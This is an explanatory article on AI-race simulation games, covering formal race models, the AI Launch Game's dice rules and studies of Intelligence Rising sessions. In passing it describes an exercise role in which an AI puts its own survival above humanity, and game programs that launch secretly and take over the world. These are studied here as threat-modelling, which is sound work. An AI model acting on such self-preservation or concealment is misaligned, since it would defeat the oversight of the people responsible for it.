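# Simulation games about the AI race: how they work and whether they change what players believe

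## What these games try to teach

Simulation games about the AI race put players in charge of the companies and governments that build or regulate artificial intelligence. Each turn, players decide how much effort to put into making their AI more powerful and how much into making it safe. They usually have a rival who faces the same choice, and they usually don't know how large the danger is. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge tested an early version as free-form role-play in 2017. Since then, policy institutes have built versions for officials, and hobbyists have put simpler ones on the web.

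### Terms

All of these are serious games, which are made mainly to teach, train or explore a question. The term dates from the 1970s. One example is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of the 2017 role-play. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) lists its purposes as exploring plausible AI futures and raising awareness of catastrophic risks.

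In a tabletop exercise, people play roles and talk through decisions as a scenario unfolds. A facilitator runs the session and often also decides what the players' actions lead to. Emergency teams use these exercises to rehearse who does what, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Tabletop exercises*. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which participants advised the US president after learning that China's ruling party had started a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) within 12 months.

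An incremental game is a browser game in which the player buys upgrades that make numbers grow faster and faster. In *AI Lab*, for instance, the player manages computing power, trains models and tries to release something useful before the money runs out. The genre suits the subject because the wish to see the numbers climb pressures the player as investors and rivals pressure a real company.

Race dynamics are the pressure on competing AI developers to give up safety for speed because a rival may finish first. For example, a company might cut its testing short because a competitor is about to release a model. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), such a race leaves less time, money and attention for safety work and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate.

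Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AI 2027 is a forecast in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. The tabletop exercise based on it has a fast takeoff, with each half-hour round covering a few months. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make an advanced AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. The same exercise uses dice to determine this. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI and rolling a character that would put its own survival above doing right by humanity.

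### The race as a formula

Most of these games are built around a single trade-off between safety and speed, because precautions slow a team down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses this trade-off in a few lines of algebra. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level then affects the outcome. The winning project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

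Suppose team A has capability c = 0.8 and precautions s = 0.5, while team B has c = 0.6 and s = 0.2. B wins by 0.4 to 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If both had taken full precautions, A would have won because it is more capable, with no risk of disaster.

A disaster would hurt B too, so its choice needs a motive. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with a quantity they call enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. When e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Winning at s = 0.2 is worth 0.2 to B, while letting A win at s = 0.5 is worth 0.5 × (1 − e). At e = 1 that is worth nothing, so B gains from the reckless win. At e = 0.5 it is worth 0.25, so B would do better to let A win.

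The safety levels in this example are arbitrary. Armstrong and colleagues instead calculate the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose both teams can see that A leads in capability by 0.2. To overtake A, B must set its safety 0.2 below A's. This benefits B only if A's safety is higher than the lead divided by the enmity, so A sets its safety at exactly that level (or at 1, if the division gives more than 1). At full enmity (e = 1), A's safety is therefore 0.2. The more capable team now wins, but the probability of disaster is still 0.8. At e = 0.5, A can raise its safety to 0.4, and at e = 0.2 or below, it can take every precaution.

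What the teams know also matters. Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which nobody knows any team's capability (their own included), races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which everyone knows everything. They draw capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum μ; the larger μ is, the more skill counts relative to corner-cutting. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

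| Teams | Enmity | μ | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Greater enmity between teams never lowers the risk. Extra teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. That made the paper an early example of an information hazard in AI, a case where spreading true information does harm. But moving from private to public knowledge can either raise or lower the risk. In the last row, where rivalry is mild and skill matters less, it lowers the risk.

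### Decisive races

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, but real research involves more luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the probability of winning depend on the size of the lead. A team that leads by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, both teams are equally likely to win. As m grows without limit, the leader's probability of winning approaches 1, as in the Armstrong model.

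Suppose team B has the same safety level as team A, 0.5, and is 0.2 behind. If B cuts its safety level to 0.2, it moves 0.1 ahead, but its own risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. At m = 1, the cut raises B's chance of winning from 45% to 52%, a small gain for so much added risk. At m = 50, the same cut raises it from almost zero to 99%. Decisive races are therefore more dangerous under most settings.

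When capabilities are public knowledge, rivals who are far apart compete less, but those who are close cut safety to get ahead. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when it is below. The earlier warning about openness therefore applies only to decisive races. They also find that risk rises when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, since each side then relies on the other's precautions.

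Their historical cases fit the pattern. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviets had four. The launch of Sputnik, a public demonstration by a close rival, set off the space race, while South Africa's secret nuclear weapons set off no race. These cases are a weak test of the model because the authors chose them to illustrate it and concede that decisiveness is hard to measure.

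### Facts, a causal picture and numbers

A game about such a race can pass on facts, a causal picture or numbers, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

Facts are things a player could look up. *AI Lab* covers the difference between overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely to perform well on new ones, and underfitting, where it learns too little from them. If the game gets this wrong, a player can find the error by checking a textbook.

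Most of the designers care about conveying a causal picture, an account of how one thing leads to another. In this case, a rival appears, each side fears falling behind, testing shrinks, and the chance of disaster grows. The maker of *AI Lab* wrote that a game "can make you feel the incentive to cut corners". *Making and meeting Moloch*, an essay by the designer of another browser game, Project Basilisk, recalls that the game began as a sermon about the market pressures that push labs to go faster. A causal picture can hold even when the numbers are rough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a table of payoffs and adds that only the order of the payoffs matters.

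*Against racing to AGI* goes on to dispute this picture, arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. There is also some evidence from people playing for themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The main analysis included 338 participants. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

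The researchers had predicted that a higher ceiling would make people more careful, but raising it from 60% to 90% made no difference. People's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. Players were, however, more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had. Those who fell behind also took more risks, although that result is less certain, since it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). These patterns support the idea that one player's racing encourages others to race. But Fernández Domingos and Han found them by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody could bring disaster on everyone.

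In these games, the designer assumes how soon events will happen and how likely they are. The AI 2027 exercise takes its pace from the forecast of the same name. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of whether self-interest could lead countries to halt work on superintelligence, sets the safety level of a racing country at 0.85. Players can't test such figures during a session. If seven sessions in ten end in catastrophe, that result reflects the rules, the dice, the players and the facilitator, and is not an estimate of the real risk.

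Changing one number in a game can change the causal picture it teaches. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race in which players copy whichever strategies do best. Suppose that skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast. If the prize is only a few steps away, most players end up ignoring safety whenever the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 78%, even though everyone would be better off if all players took precautions at any risk above 33%. If the prize is very far off, players who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move do well, and they keep much of the development safe even when unsafe work is hard to detect. A designer who puts the prize ten turns away will therefore teach that developers need outside regulation, while one who puts it a million turns away will teach that they can largely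 keep each other in check.

Predd and colleagues report that players' advice in the RAND sessions also depended on how much time they thought there was to act and on whether they expected the first country to reach AGI to gain a real advantage. Those who expected such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

### Changing a belief and making it more accurate

Several designers say they want to reach people who do not yet have a view. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the team hopes that millions of people will eventually play through a takeoff and understand its dynamics and risks. Nick's *A browser game about AI safety* describes a game meant for friends and relatives who have heard of alignment but do not see why it matters.

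Asking players the same questions before and after a session can show whether their beliefs changed but not, on its own, whether they improved. A player might give a 20% chance that AI will outdo people at most jobs by 2030, play a game with a fast takeoff, and then say 60%. Which estimate was better depends on whether that happens, but a survey on the day records the same 40-point shift either way. Factual beliefs can be checked against known answers, and causal beliefs can at least be compared with models and experiments. Probability estimates can't be checked until the outcomes are known, and even then a single outcome is weak evidence, because a forecaster's 60% is sound if, across many forecasts, things given 60% happen about 60% of the time.

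The first official version of Intelligence Rising, built around 2019, made AI advance faster than its designers' own median estimates. The designers wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than they had expected, and a short timeline also kept the game's political world familiar. They did not intend the pace as a forecast, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit with some chagrin that it turned out closer to reality than their real estimates. A player who left a session in 2020 expecting faster progress had therefore moved in the right direction, but because of a number the designers had chosen for its effect on players.

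## The AI Launch Game: a dice game about pressing one's luck

The AI Launch Game reduces the race between AI developers to a few numbers and a six-sided die. Four to eight players aged ten or over can play it in 20 to 40 minutes. Its designer published it on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, as the last of three posts about organisations that knowingly risk setting off an AI program they cannot control. All three went up at once, and a reader commented under the first, *Press Your Luck (1/3)*, that the three posts might not get the attention they deserved. The forum later moved the first post back to the top of its front page for the same reason.

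### Pressing one's luck

In a press-your-luck game, players repeat a risky action until they choose to stop or lose what they have built up. *Press Your Luck (1/3)* gives an example with six players and six turns. During a turn, someone rolls a die every 20 seconds, and the rolls add up to a shared total. Between rolls, any player can bank the total so far. If a 6 comes up, everyone who hasn't banked scores nothing for that turn. Whoever banked the most then gets 10 extra points, unless there is a tie.

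Without the bonus, rolling again raises a player's average score only while the total is below 15. Each roll has a 1/6 chance of losing the whole total and otherwise adds between 1 and 5 points. The average gain is therefore 2.5 points and the average loss is a sixth of the total, which are equal at 15. A player who rolls once more at 16 ends up with 15.8 points on average, slightly less than the 16 they could have banked.

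The bonus gives players a reason to keep rolling. Suppose two players are left at 16 and one of them banks. If the other banks too, they tie and nobody gets the bonus. If the other rolls once more and survives, they get a higher total and the bonus. Rolling therefore gives an average score of 24.2 points, compared with 16 for banking. Outlasting a rival by one roll raises a player's average score at any total below 65. Both players can work this out, so both may stay in long after either would have stopped if playing alone.

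Scores from earlier turns matter too, since a player who is behind has more reason to gamble. Fernández Domingos and Han saw signs of this in their race experiment. They also found that people whose first choice was unsafe made more unsafe choices later, though this link was only marginally significant in their fullest analysis.

### The rules

Each player in the AI Launch Game runs a large software developer. A Corporate player might run a division of Google, and an Academic player might run a department at MIT. The game needs at least two of each. Every developer has a program that can read other programs and write better versions of them. The program's Power is how much it improves its target each time. Launching the program means leaving it to improve itself indefinitely without human intervention, and its Safety is how unlikely humanity is to regret the launch. Corporate players also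 have a business program, whose Market value is its ability to win market share. All these values start at 101.

A turn represents one year and has four phases. In the Declaration Phase, Academic players announce their exact Safety. Corporate players may understate theirs but not overstate it. Nobody has to announce Power. The players can then spend up to a minute discussing whether any program has already launched and whether someone should launch one on purpose.

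In the Launch Phase, players can choose to launch their programs, openly or in secret. Everyone who has not openly launched then rolls a die, including players who launched in secret, so that their launches stay hidden. A player whose program has not launched adds 1 to the roll. If the result is smaller than the exponent of the program's Power, the program launches on its own. The exponent is one less than the number of digits in the Power (2 for 986, 5 for 947,000).

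In the Decision Phase, each player chooses one property to improve. They multiply its value by their Power, divide by 100 and round up to three significant figures. For example, a company with a Power of 115 and a Market value of 101 can raise Market to 117. A player whose program has launched must improve Power every year, keep an undeclared launch hidden and try to avoid a takeover.

Only companies take part in the Market Phase. Each announces a number no higher than its Market value and no lower than any number it has announced before, and they split the year's profits in proportion to these numbers. A company gets a black mark from its investors if its share is average or worse and has not grown since the previous year. The company with the largest share takes over any company that gets four black marks in a row, and immediately takes over any company whose share drops below 10%. The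 buyer shuts down the other company's program if it has launched, chooses which of the two AI programs to keep, and can use the one it doesn't keep once to improve Power or Safety. Under the basic rules, a takeover is the only way to stop a launched program.

The game ends when a year begins with any program's Power above 10 billion, which means computers have taken over the world. A player then rolls a die and adds 3. If the result is higher than the exponent of the winning program's Safety, humanity regrets the launch and everyone loses. Otherwise, the winners depend on how the program launched. A company that launched it deliberately wins alone. If an Academic player launched it deliberately, all the Academic players who publicly agreed to the launch win. If it launched itself, the company with the highest Market and the Academic player with the highest Safety share the win.

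### The danger zone

A program uses its own Power to improve its Power, so growth is slow at first and then explosive. A player who works on nothing else goes from 101 to 103, 107, 115, 133, 177, 314 and 986 in the first seven years. The next three years bring 9,730, then 947,000, then 8.97 billion. The risk of an accidental launch rises with it:

| Power | Exponent | Rolls that launch the program | Risk in that year |
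|---|---|---|---|
| 986 or less | 2 | none | 0 |
| 9,730 | 3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 947,000 | 5 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1/2 |
| 8.97 billion | 9 | any | 1 |

To reach 8.97 billion without an accident, a player must survive the rolls at 9,730 and 947,000. The probability is 5/6 × 1/2 = 5/12, or about 42%. But 8.97 billion is below the 10 billion that ends the game, so the player faces another Launch Phase. Every roll in that phase launches the program, so the player can avoid an accident only by launching on purpose.

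Whether an accidental launch ends in disaster depends on Safety. If Safety is below 10,000, the final roll always brings doom. From 10,000 to 99,999, the risk is 5/6, and each additional digit lowers it by 1/6, until it reaches zero at 1 billion (an exponent of 9).

### Why safety loses the race

A careful player might stop raising Power at 986, the last harmless value, with Safety still at 101. Each year of safety work then multiplies Safety by 9.86. Safety reaches 957,000 after four years, 918 million after seven, and 9.06 billion after eight, which is enough to make the final roll safe. But a rival who started from the same position and kept working on Power would pass 10 billion in four years. The final roll would then use the rival's Safety, not the careful player's, and if the rival's was still 101, doom would be certain.

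The careful player could raise Power further before turning to Safety, because a more powerful program does safety work faster. But each extra year spent on Power carries a launch risk. The table below is for a player who starts at a Power of 986 and a Safety of 101, raises Power to the value in the first column, works on Safety until its exponent is 9, and then launches on purpose.

| Power during safety work | Yearly multiplier for Safety | Years of safety work | Chance of finishing without an accidental launch | Chance of avoiding doom if no rival gets there first |
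|---|---|---|---|---|
| 986 | 9.86 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 9,730 | 97.3 | 4 | 48% | 59% |
| 947,000 | 9,470 | 2 | 21% | 28% |
| 8.97 billion | 89.7 million | 1 | 0% | 0% |

In the middle rows, the chance of avoiding doom is higher than the chance of finishing, because a program that launches partway through may already have enough Safety to pass the final roll. At 8.97 billion, one year of safety work would be enough, but the program always launches before the work can start because the Launch Phase comes before the Decision Phase.

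None of these plans beats a rival who works only on Power. Power does not grow during a year spent on Safety, so the careful player finishes one year behind the rival for each such year.

A player can become that rival without choosing to, because a program can launch by accident. The player must then put every later year into Power and can keep the launch secret. If four players each raise their Power to 9,730, the chance that at least one program launches by accident in the next Launch Phase is 52%, and with eight players it is 77%.

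The players could avoid all this by agreeing to stop at 986 until somebody has finished the safety work. But Power is secret, so they couldn't check that everyone had stopped. They would also disagree about who should launch the finished program, because every company would lose if an Academic player launched it, and everyone else would lose if a company did.

### What the designer saw in play

After playing the basic version, the designer reported that Academic players had no reason to invest in Safety until just before Power reached risky levels. Under the growth formula, a year of safety work at a Power of 101 raises Safety from 101 to 103, while at 986 the same year raises it to 996. Early safety work is therefore almost worthless, and players lose nothing by waiting, as long as they stop in time. This lesson depends on safety research speeding up in step with AI's abilities. If some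 safety work took a fixed number of years however powerful the program was, players would have a reason to start early.

Corporate players did best when they colluded. If two companies announce the same number every year, each has an average share that never grows, so both keep collecting black marks. If they take turns announcing a slightly higher number, neither gets four black marks in a row. They can then spend very little time on Market and put the rest into Power or Safety.

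The world also tended to end in doom when players disagreed about whether a rival's win was better or worse than everyone losing. In the formal race model, this preference is called enmity. Suppose a company's Safety has an exponent of 5, which gives it a 1/3 chance of passing the final roll, and a rival is about to win safely but the company can still launch first. At full enmity, where a rival's win is as bad as doom, the company should launch. If it values the rival's safe win at more than a third of its own, it should hold back.

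The rules do not specify how bad doom is compared with an ordinary defeat. In most board games all losses count the same, so a player who is about to lose anyway may see no reason not to risk the end of the world. The head of a real company would suffer the consequences. The doom in these sessions may therefore reflect how people play board games more than how developers would behave. The designer also reports only general impressions, not how many groups played or how often the world ended.

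The designer seems to have cared more about the arguments the game starts. When a group writes its own variants, even just by rewording the aim of the game, its members have to discuss which motives are realistic, which reveals their hidden assumptions. They can also change one rule at a time to see which details affect the best strategy and which can stay crude.

### Variants

In the simplest variant, each player privately rolls a die for every property and adds 100 to get its starting value, so Power can begin anywhere from 101 to 106. Because this small difference compounds, a player who starts at 106 and works only on Power passes the end threshold in nine years, while one who starts at 101 needs eleven.

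Another variant makes Academic players compete on Safety much as companies compete on Market. They may now understate their Safety too. If an Academic player's share of total Safety drops below 10%, or fails to grow for three years in a row, the player loses its funding and a more prestigious institution takes it over. This gives Academic players a reason to work on Safety from the start, although the work still achieves little while Power is low.

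The designer also suggests letting launched programs attack. Two or more can ally for one turn and, instead of growing, destroy a developer whose program has less than a tenth of their combined Power. Players can launch a program just for an attack, and it then returns to being unlaunched.

Audits deal more directly with secrecy. Once a turn, players can inspect one developer and make its program's properties public, including whether it has launched, if at least two-thirds of them agree. If they find an unannounced launch, the program goes back to being unlaunched and loses some Power, provided the auditors agree on how much within a minute.

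The audited developer and everyone who voted for the audit skip their Decision Phase that year. An audit in a six-player game needs four votes, so if four players vote to audit a fifth, only the sixth makes progress that year. Late in the game, that could take the sixth player's Power from 947,000 to 8.97 billion. Each player may therefore want an audit but prefer that others vote for it.

The designer's last suggestion is to let an umpire secretly decide where the danger zone begins. The threshold would then be a hidden state, a quantity that affects outcomes but that players can't see. In the basic game, everyone knows that 986 is harmless and 9,730 is not, so a careful player knows where to stop. With an umpire, even 986 might be dangerous, so deciding when to stop would itself be a gamble. A player who stopped one step earlier, at 314, would need 15 years to make the final roll safe,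 compared with eight at 986.

The designer also asks what would happen if safety research could lower the chance of an accidental launch or help players learn where the danger starts. Early research would then be useful even at low Power. A player at 314 Power who learned that 986 was harmless could move up a step and finish the safety work several years sooner.

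## Intelligence Rising: teams of states and companies, with a facilitator

In Intelligence Rising, players run governments and technology companies and can attempt almost anything those organisations could do. A facilitator decides the results and tells the players, a role largely filled by fixed rules in the AI Launch Game. A session lasts about four hours and covers a decade or more.

### From free role-play to a charity

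In July 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), acted out the future of AI with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. According to CSER's page about the game, *Intelligence Rising*, this first attempt "did not end well".

Avin continued to develop the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events with 3 to 70 players each. For the first two years the game had hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles, which ranged from heads of government to weapons makers and campaigners, and did whatever they had time for. The designers wanted players to be realistic but not too cautious, so about one action in ten was meant to be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening in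 reality.

In one of these games, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. Their story ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income and a new AGI. Sources in the story were between 25% and 75% confident that the AGI was safe.

The stories varied so much that the designers struggled to see patterns in them, and the outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of the world. In September 2019 the designers and several collaborators therefore spent five days in Oxford turning the role-play into a tabletop game with four teams, numbered resources and a map of future technologies. They held a second workshop in February 2020. When the pandemic began, they moved the game to Google Slides and the chat service Discord, and started testing that version in April 2020. In-person sessions resumed in 2022, and the facilitators found players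 more inventive and less likely to be reading their email than online.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which reflects newer research on how to govern the most advanced AI. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity founded in 2022, now runs the game. The original contributors transferred their rights to the charity in 2024. CSER counts five versions, including an educational board game and a free-form role-play for AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

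The game has changed with the industry, and by March 2025 its company teams could represent OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. Sessions took four to five hours, or three in a shortened version, and attempts to cut the game further had failed. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted to bring the game to officials in Washington, especially in the Trump administration.

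The charity has also moved into other subjects. It joined Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to present *Science 2030*, a role-play about the next five years of AI in science, in a session described in SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge*. Labocine's catalogue entry for *Intelligence Rising* (2026) describes a documentary in which the writer Yuval Harari and leaders from the EU, China and the United States play a war game about AI. The game is probably Intelligence Rising, judging by the film's title.

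### A turn, step by step

The online version has four teams, usually of two or three people each: the US government, the Chinese government, an American company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. The designers had tried other roles in the free-form games and found that players who could neither build advanced AI nor directly regulate it had few useful moves and seldom changed the outcome.

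Each team has a score for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power (hacking and defence against it) and budget. It also has a supply of AI talent, a single resource that represents researchers, data and computing power.

Each turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for players, plans for four to six turns. CSER's page mentions games that cover ten to fourteen years, which would need five to seven turns.

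At the start of each turn, teams plan among themselves and negotiate with the others. Each team then chooses two policy actions, which it describes in its own words. A government might pass a law, blockade a port or offer visas to foreign researchers. At least one of the two actions must be public. With only two actions, a US team that uses one on an election and the other on Taiwan has none left for AI.

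Each team must also assign all its AI talent. Basic research opens the next level of technology, while development turns a known technology into products and capabilities that raise the team's scores. Research can be secret too. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose. The facilitator then resolves all the choices at once, reports the results of secret moves privately and narrates the two years.

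Whether an attempt works depends on a roll of six-sided dice, where each 5 or 6 is a success. In the first tabletop version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent assigned to it. If one success is enough, a project works 33% of the time with one die, 70% with three and 87% with five.

The first tabletop version had a branching technology tree, a diagram showing which discoveries lead to others. Avin and colleagues report that the growing number of options overwhelmed players, and that some picked at random. The online version has two lanes. One covers language and world modelling, and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. A general language model, at the bottom of the language lane, gives a team one unit of talent. The team can then develop a text-completion product for one point of budget, or automated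 propaganda for one point of soft power.

The designers put "radically transformative AI" at the top, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. One form is AGI, which in this game means a system that acts on its own to pursue goals. The other is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of specialised systems that together can do the same range of work.

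Some applications bring predefined "concerns", harmful side effects that teams can spend actions to reduce. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls when teams leave concerns unaddressed or commit hostile acts against each other.

A team wins if it keeps one of its four scores at least 3 points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if any team develops transformative AI without enough safety work. The rules have no shared victory, so enmity between teams matters here too.

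The rules also leave open how to decide whether an advanced AI is safe. Teams can research safety technologies in advance, and a die roll usually decides the outcome, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that facilitators handled this differently. The chance of catastrophe, the most important number in the game, therefore depends partly on who runs the session. Facilitators also differed over what happens when a government tries to nationalise a company.

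### The Singapore Agreement

Gruetzemacher ran one online session for a group from AI Safety Camp, a training programme for people who want to work on AI safety. Two people played the US government, and China, Tencent and Alphabet had one player each.

China's player had played before and expected this group to be kind and cooperative. The player planned to appear agreeable while secretly building up cyber power. China began with 5 points of cyber power and the United States with 4, and holding a 3-point lead for a turn would win the game.

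The US team spent three turns, or six years of game time, negotiating what the players called the Singapore Agreement. The United States would stop Alphabet from making AI more capable, China would do the same with Tencent, and everyone would publish their safety research. But companies that no player controlled, such as OpenAI, carried on as before. In the second draft, China's player also left out a promise not to hack, which would have lowered China's cyber power by one point. The US team signed in a hurry and didn't notice the omission.

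When China came close to winning on cyber power, the US team agreed to let Alphabet break the agreement and research cyber weapons, but Alphabet pursued AGI instead. Its player meant to do this secretly but didn't understand how secret moves worked, so everyone saw it. China attacked Alphabet with 3 points of hard power and 7 of cyber power, leaving the company with one unit of talent, and its roll for AGI failed. The United States, under a newly elected populist president, responded with nuclear weapons. But China spent years checking a CAIS system, passed the safety roll on a ten-sided die and imposed communist rule on the world.

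One of the US players later found it unnerving how easily a slim chance of winning had outweighed the wish to cooperate. When Alphabet made its move, the team had already used both its actions and had two minutes left to respond. The player had never before had a gut feeling for how such a mistake could end everything. But during the game the player had also realised that a rival's victory would be better than everyone losing, and had decided not to act on this because it would spoil a competitive game.

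The collapse therefore came partly from confusion about the rules and partly from a wish for a good contest, so it is weak evidence of what real governments would do. It is some evidence that the game can make a player feel the pressure to defect, which is what its designers want.

### How the designers studied 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for patterns across 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. They left out games that used the policy tree. Avin facilitated 20 of the sessions, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, with some overlap. All three had helped to design the game, and they wrote the study with Alexander Saeri, who had facilitated none of the sessions.

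After each game, facilitators were supposed to fill in a form describing its early, middle, late and final stages and rating how far each of eleven themes, such as espionage or agreements between states, had come up. They did this for 17 games and wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of all games. At least about 15 games had neither a form nor a report, so the facilitators had only their memories of them.

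Saeri gave each facilitator their own old forms to reread. Each then listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the games had changed the facilitator's own views. The three put their answers on an online whiteboard, grouped the similar ones and agreed on labels. The recurring storylines formed 12 groups.

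The three facilitators made their lists separately, so none of them could simply go along with the others at that stage. But they had been exchanging lessons from their games for years, so a point that all three listed doesn't amount to three independent observations. They also rarely say how many games a pattern appeared in, and describe most of their results as happening "often", "in most games" or "in quite a few".

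The players were an unusual group:

| Who played | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and non-profit organisations | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Members of the effective altruism movement pay close attention to AI risk, and many work on it. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. People already working in the field made up more than half the players in at least 10 games, and people in training made up more than half in another 15. Another 14 games had at least a couple of players from either group. Nearly half the sessions took place in the UK. Government officials, whom the designers particularly want to reach, aren't counted separately.

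### What kept happening

When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. In their 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. A typical company team warned both governments about the dangers of AI during negotiations, then put most of its talent into making AI more capable. Near the top of the technology tree, it rushed to fill in the missing safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it.

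No team that was about to deploy transformative AI chose to wait because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. This is the study's most striking result, because no rule forced it and many players knew the arguments for waiting. It is also less likely than the other results to be misremembered, since a team that waited would have stood out.

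The result is narrower than it sounds, because in some games the players agreed to pause before anyone had built the technology, and the facilitators say this often prevented a catastrophe. In the Singapore session, China did spend years checking its system, but by then it had no serious rival left. As in the AI Launch Game, a bad ending has no real consequences for the players, and after nearly four hours they may want to see how the story ends.

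Several teams often reached transformative AI together on the final turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and a single failure meant a bad ending for everyone. If each team had a 70% chance of success, two teams would both succeed 49% of the time, and three teams would all succeed only 34% of the time. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's safety level matters.

These joint finishes are weak evidence that a real race would be close. They often followed a breakthrough that had become public, which the facilitator had sometimes introduced as an independent discovery. Players who know the game is about to end also have little reason to save talent for later.

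Teams that fell behind often turned to theft or force. Stealing an AI model or the secrets behind it was among the most common events. When one side led in cyber power and the other in AI research, a theft on the last turn could make the race even. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. The rules gave the attackers a motive, because a rival's safe AI meant defeat. But the facilitators think real governments could have a similar motive if they saw a rival's AI as a threat to their existence, and they came to favour agreements that guarantee each country's independence whoever builds the technology first.

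Computing power became a source of conflict in most games. In about a third of the most recent ones, China used military force to take over Taiwan's chip factories. This set back American companies but did not stop AI progress.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. In those games, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would keep its word, and could make cheating harder if the players had put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of AI talent cheated. The facilitators saw the best results when players recognised the danger early, built up trust over several turns and then signed a treaty with strong checks, though even then the ending usually depended on a die roll.

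Other patterns come more directly from the way the designers built the game or the facilitators ran it:

| What the facilitators saw | What encourages it |
|---|---|
| Governments react late, and stability drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | The designers made companies race ahead and create new concerns unless governments act early |
| US policy changes course and its agreements lapse | A die roll decides a US election every two turns |
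| China takes over its AI companies more easily than the United States does | Facilitators make the US team pass extra checks, which stand for Congress or the courts |
| Teams compete for AI talent | More talent means better chances in research |

### Whose beliefs changed

The facilitators also report that big changes in players' beliefs are possible. They say the game made transformative AI a normal topic of conversation, even in workplaces where it might have seemed too speculative. Players tended to arrive fairly confident about how AI would develop and leave with more respect for the uncertainty. They also came to see how easily people with different goals could frustrate their plans, and how much cybersecurity and computing power matter.

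Gruetzemacher and colleagues present all this as impressions from talking with players during and just after the games. They did not measure anyone's beliefs for the study, although CSER says the team surveys participants before and after play and will publish the results separately. Facilitators who designed the game and hope it works may more clearly remember the players who changed their minds than those who didn't. Because nearly every session included people from the field or in training for it, some players probably arrived already believing what the game is meant to teach.

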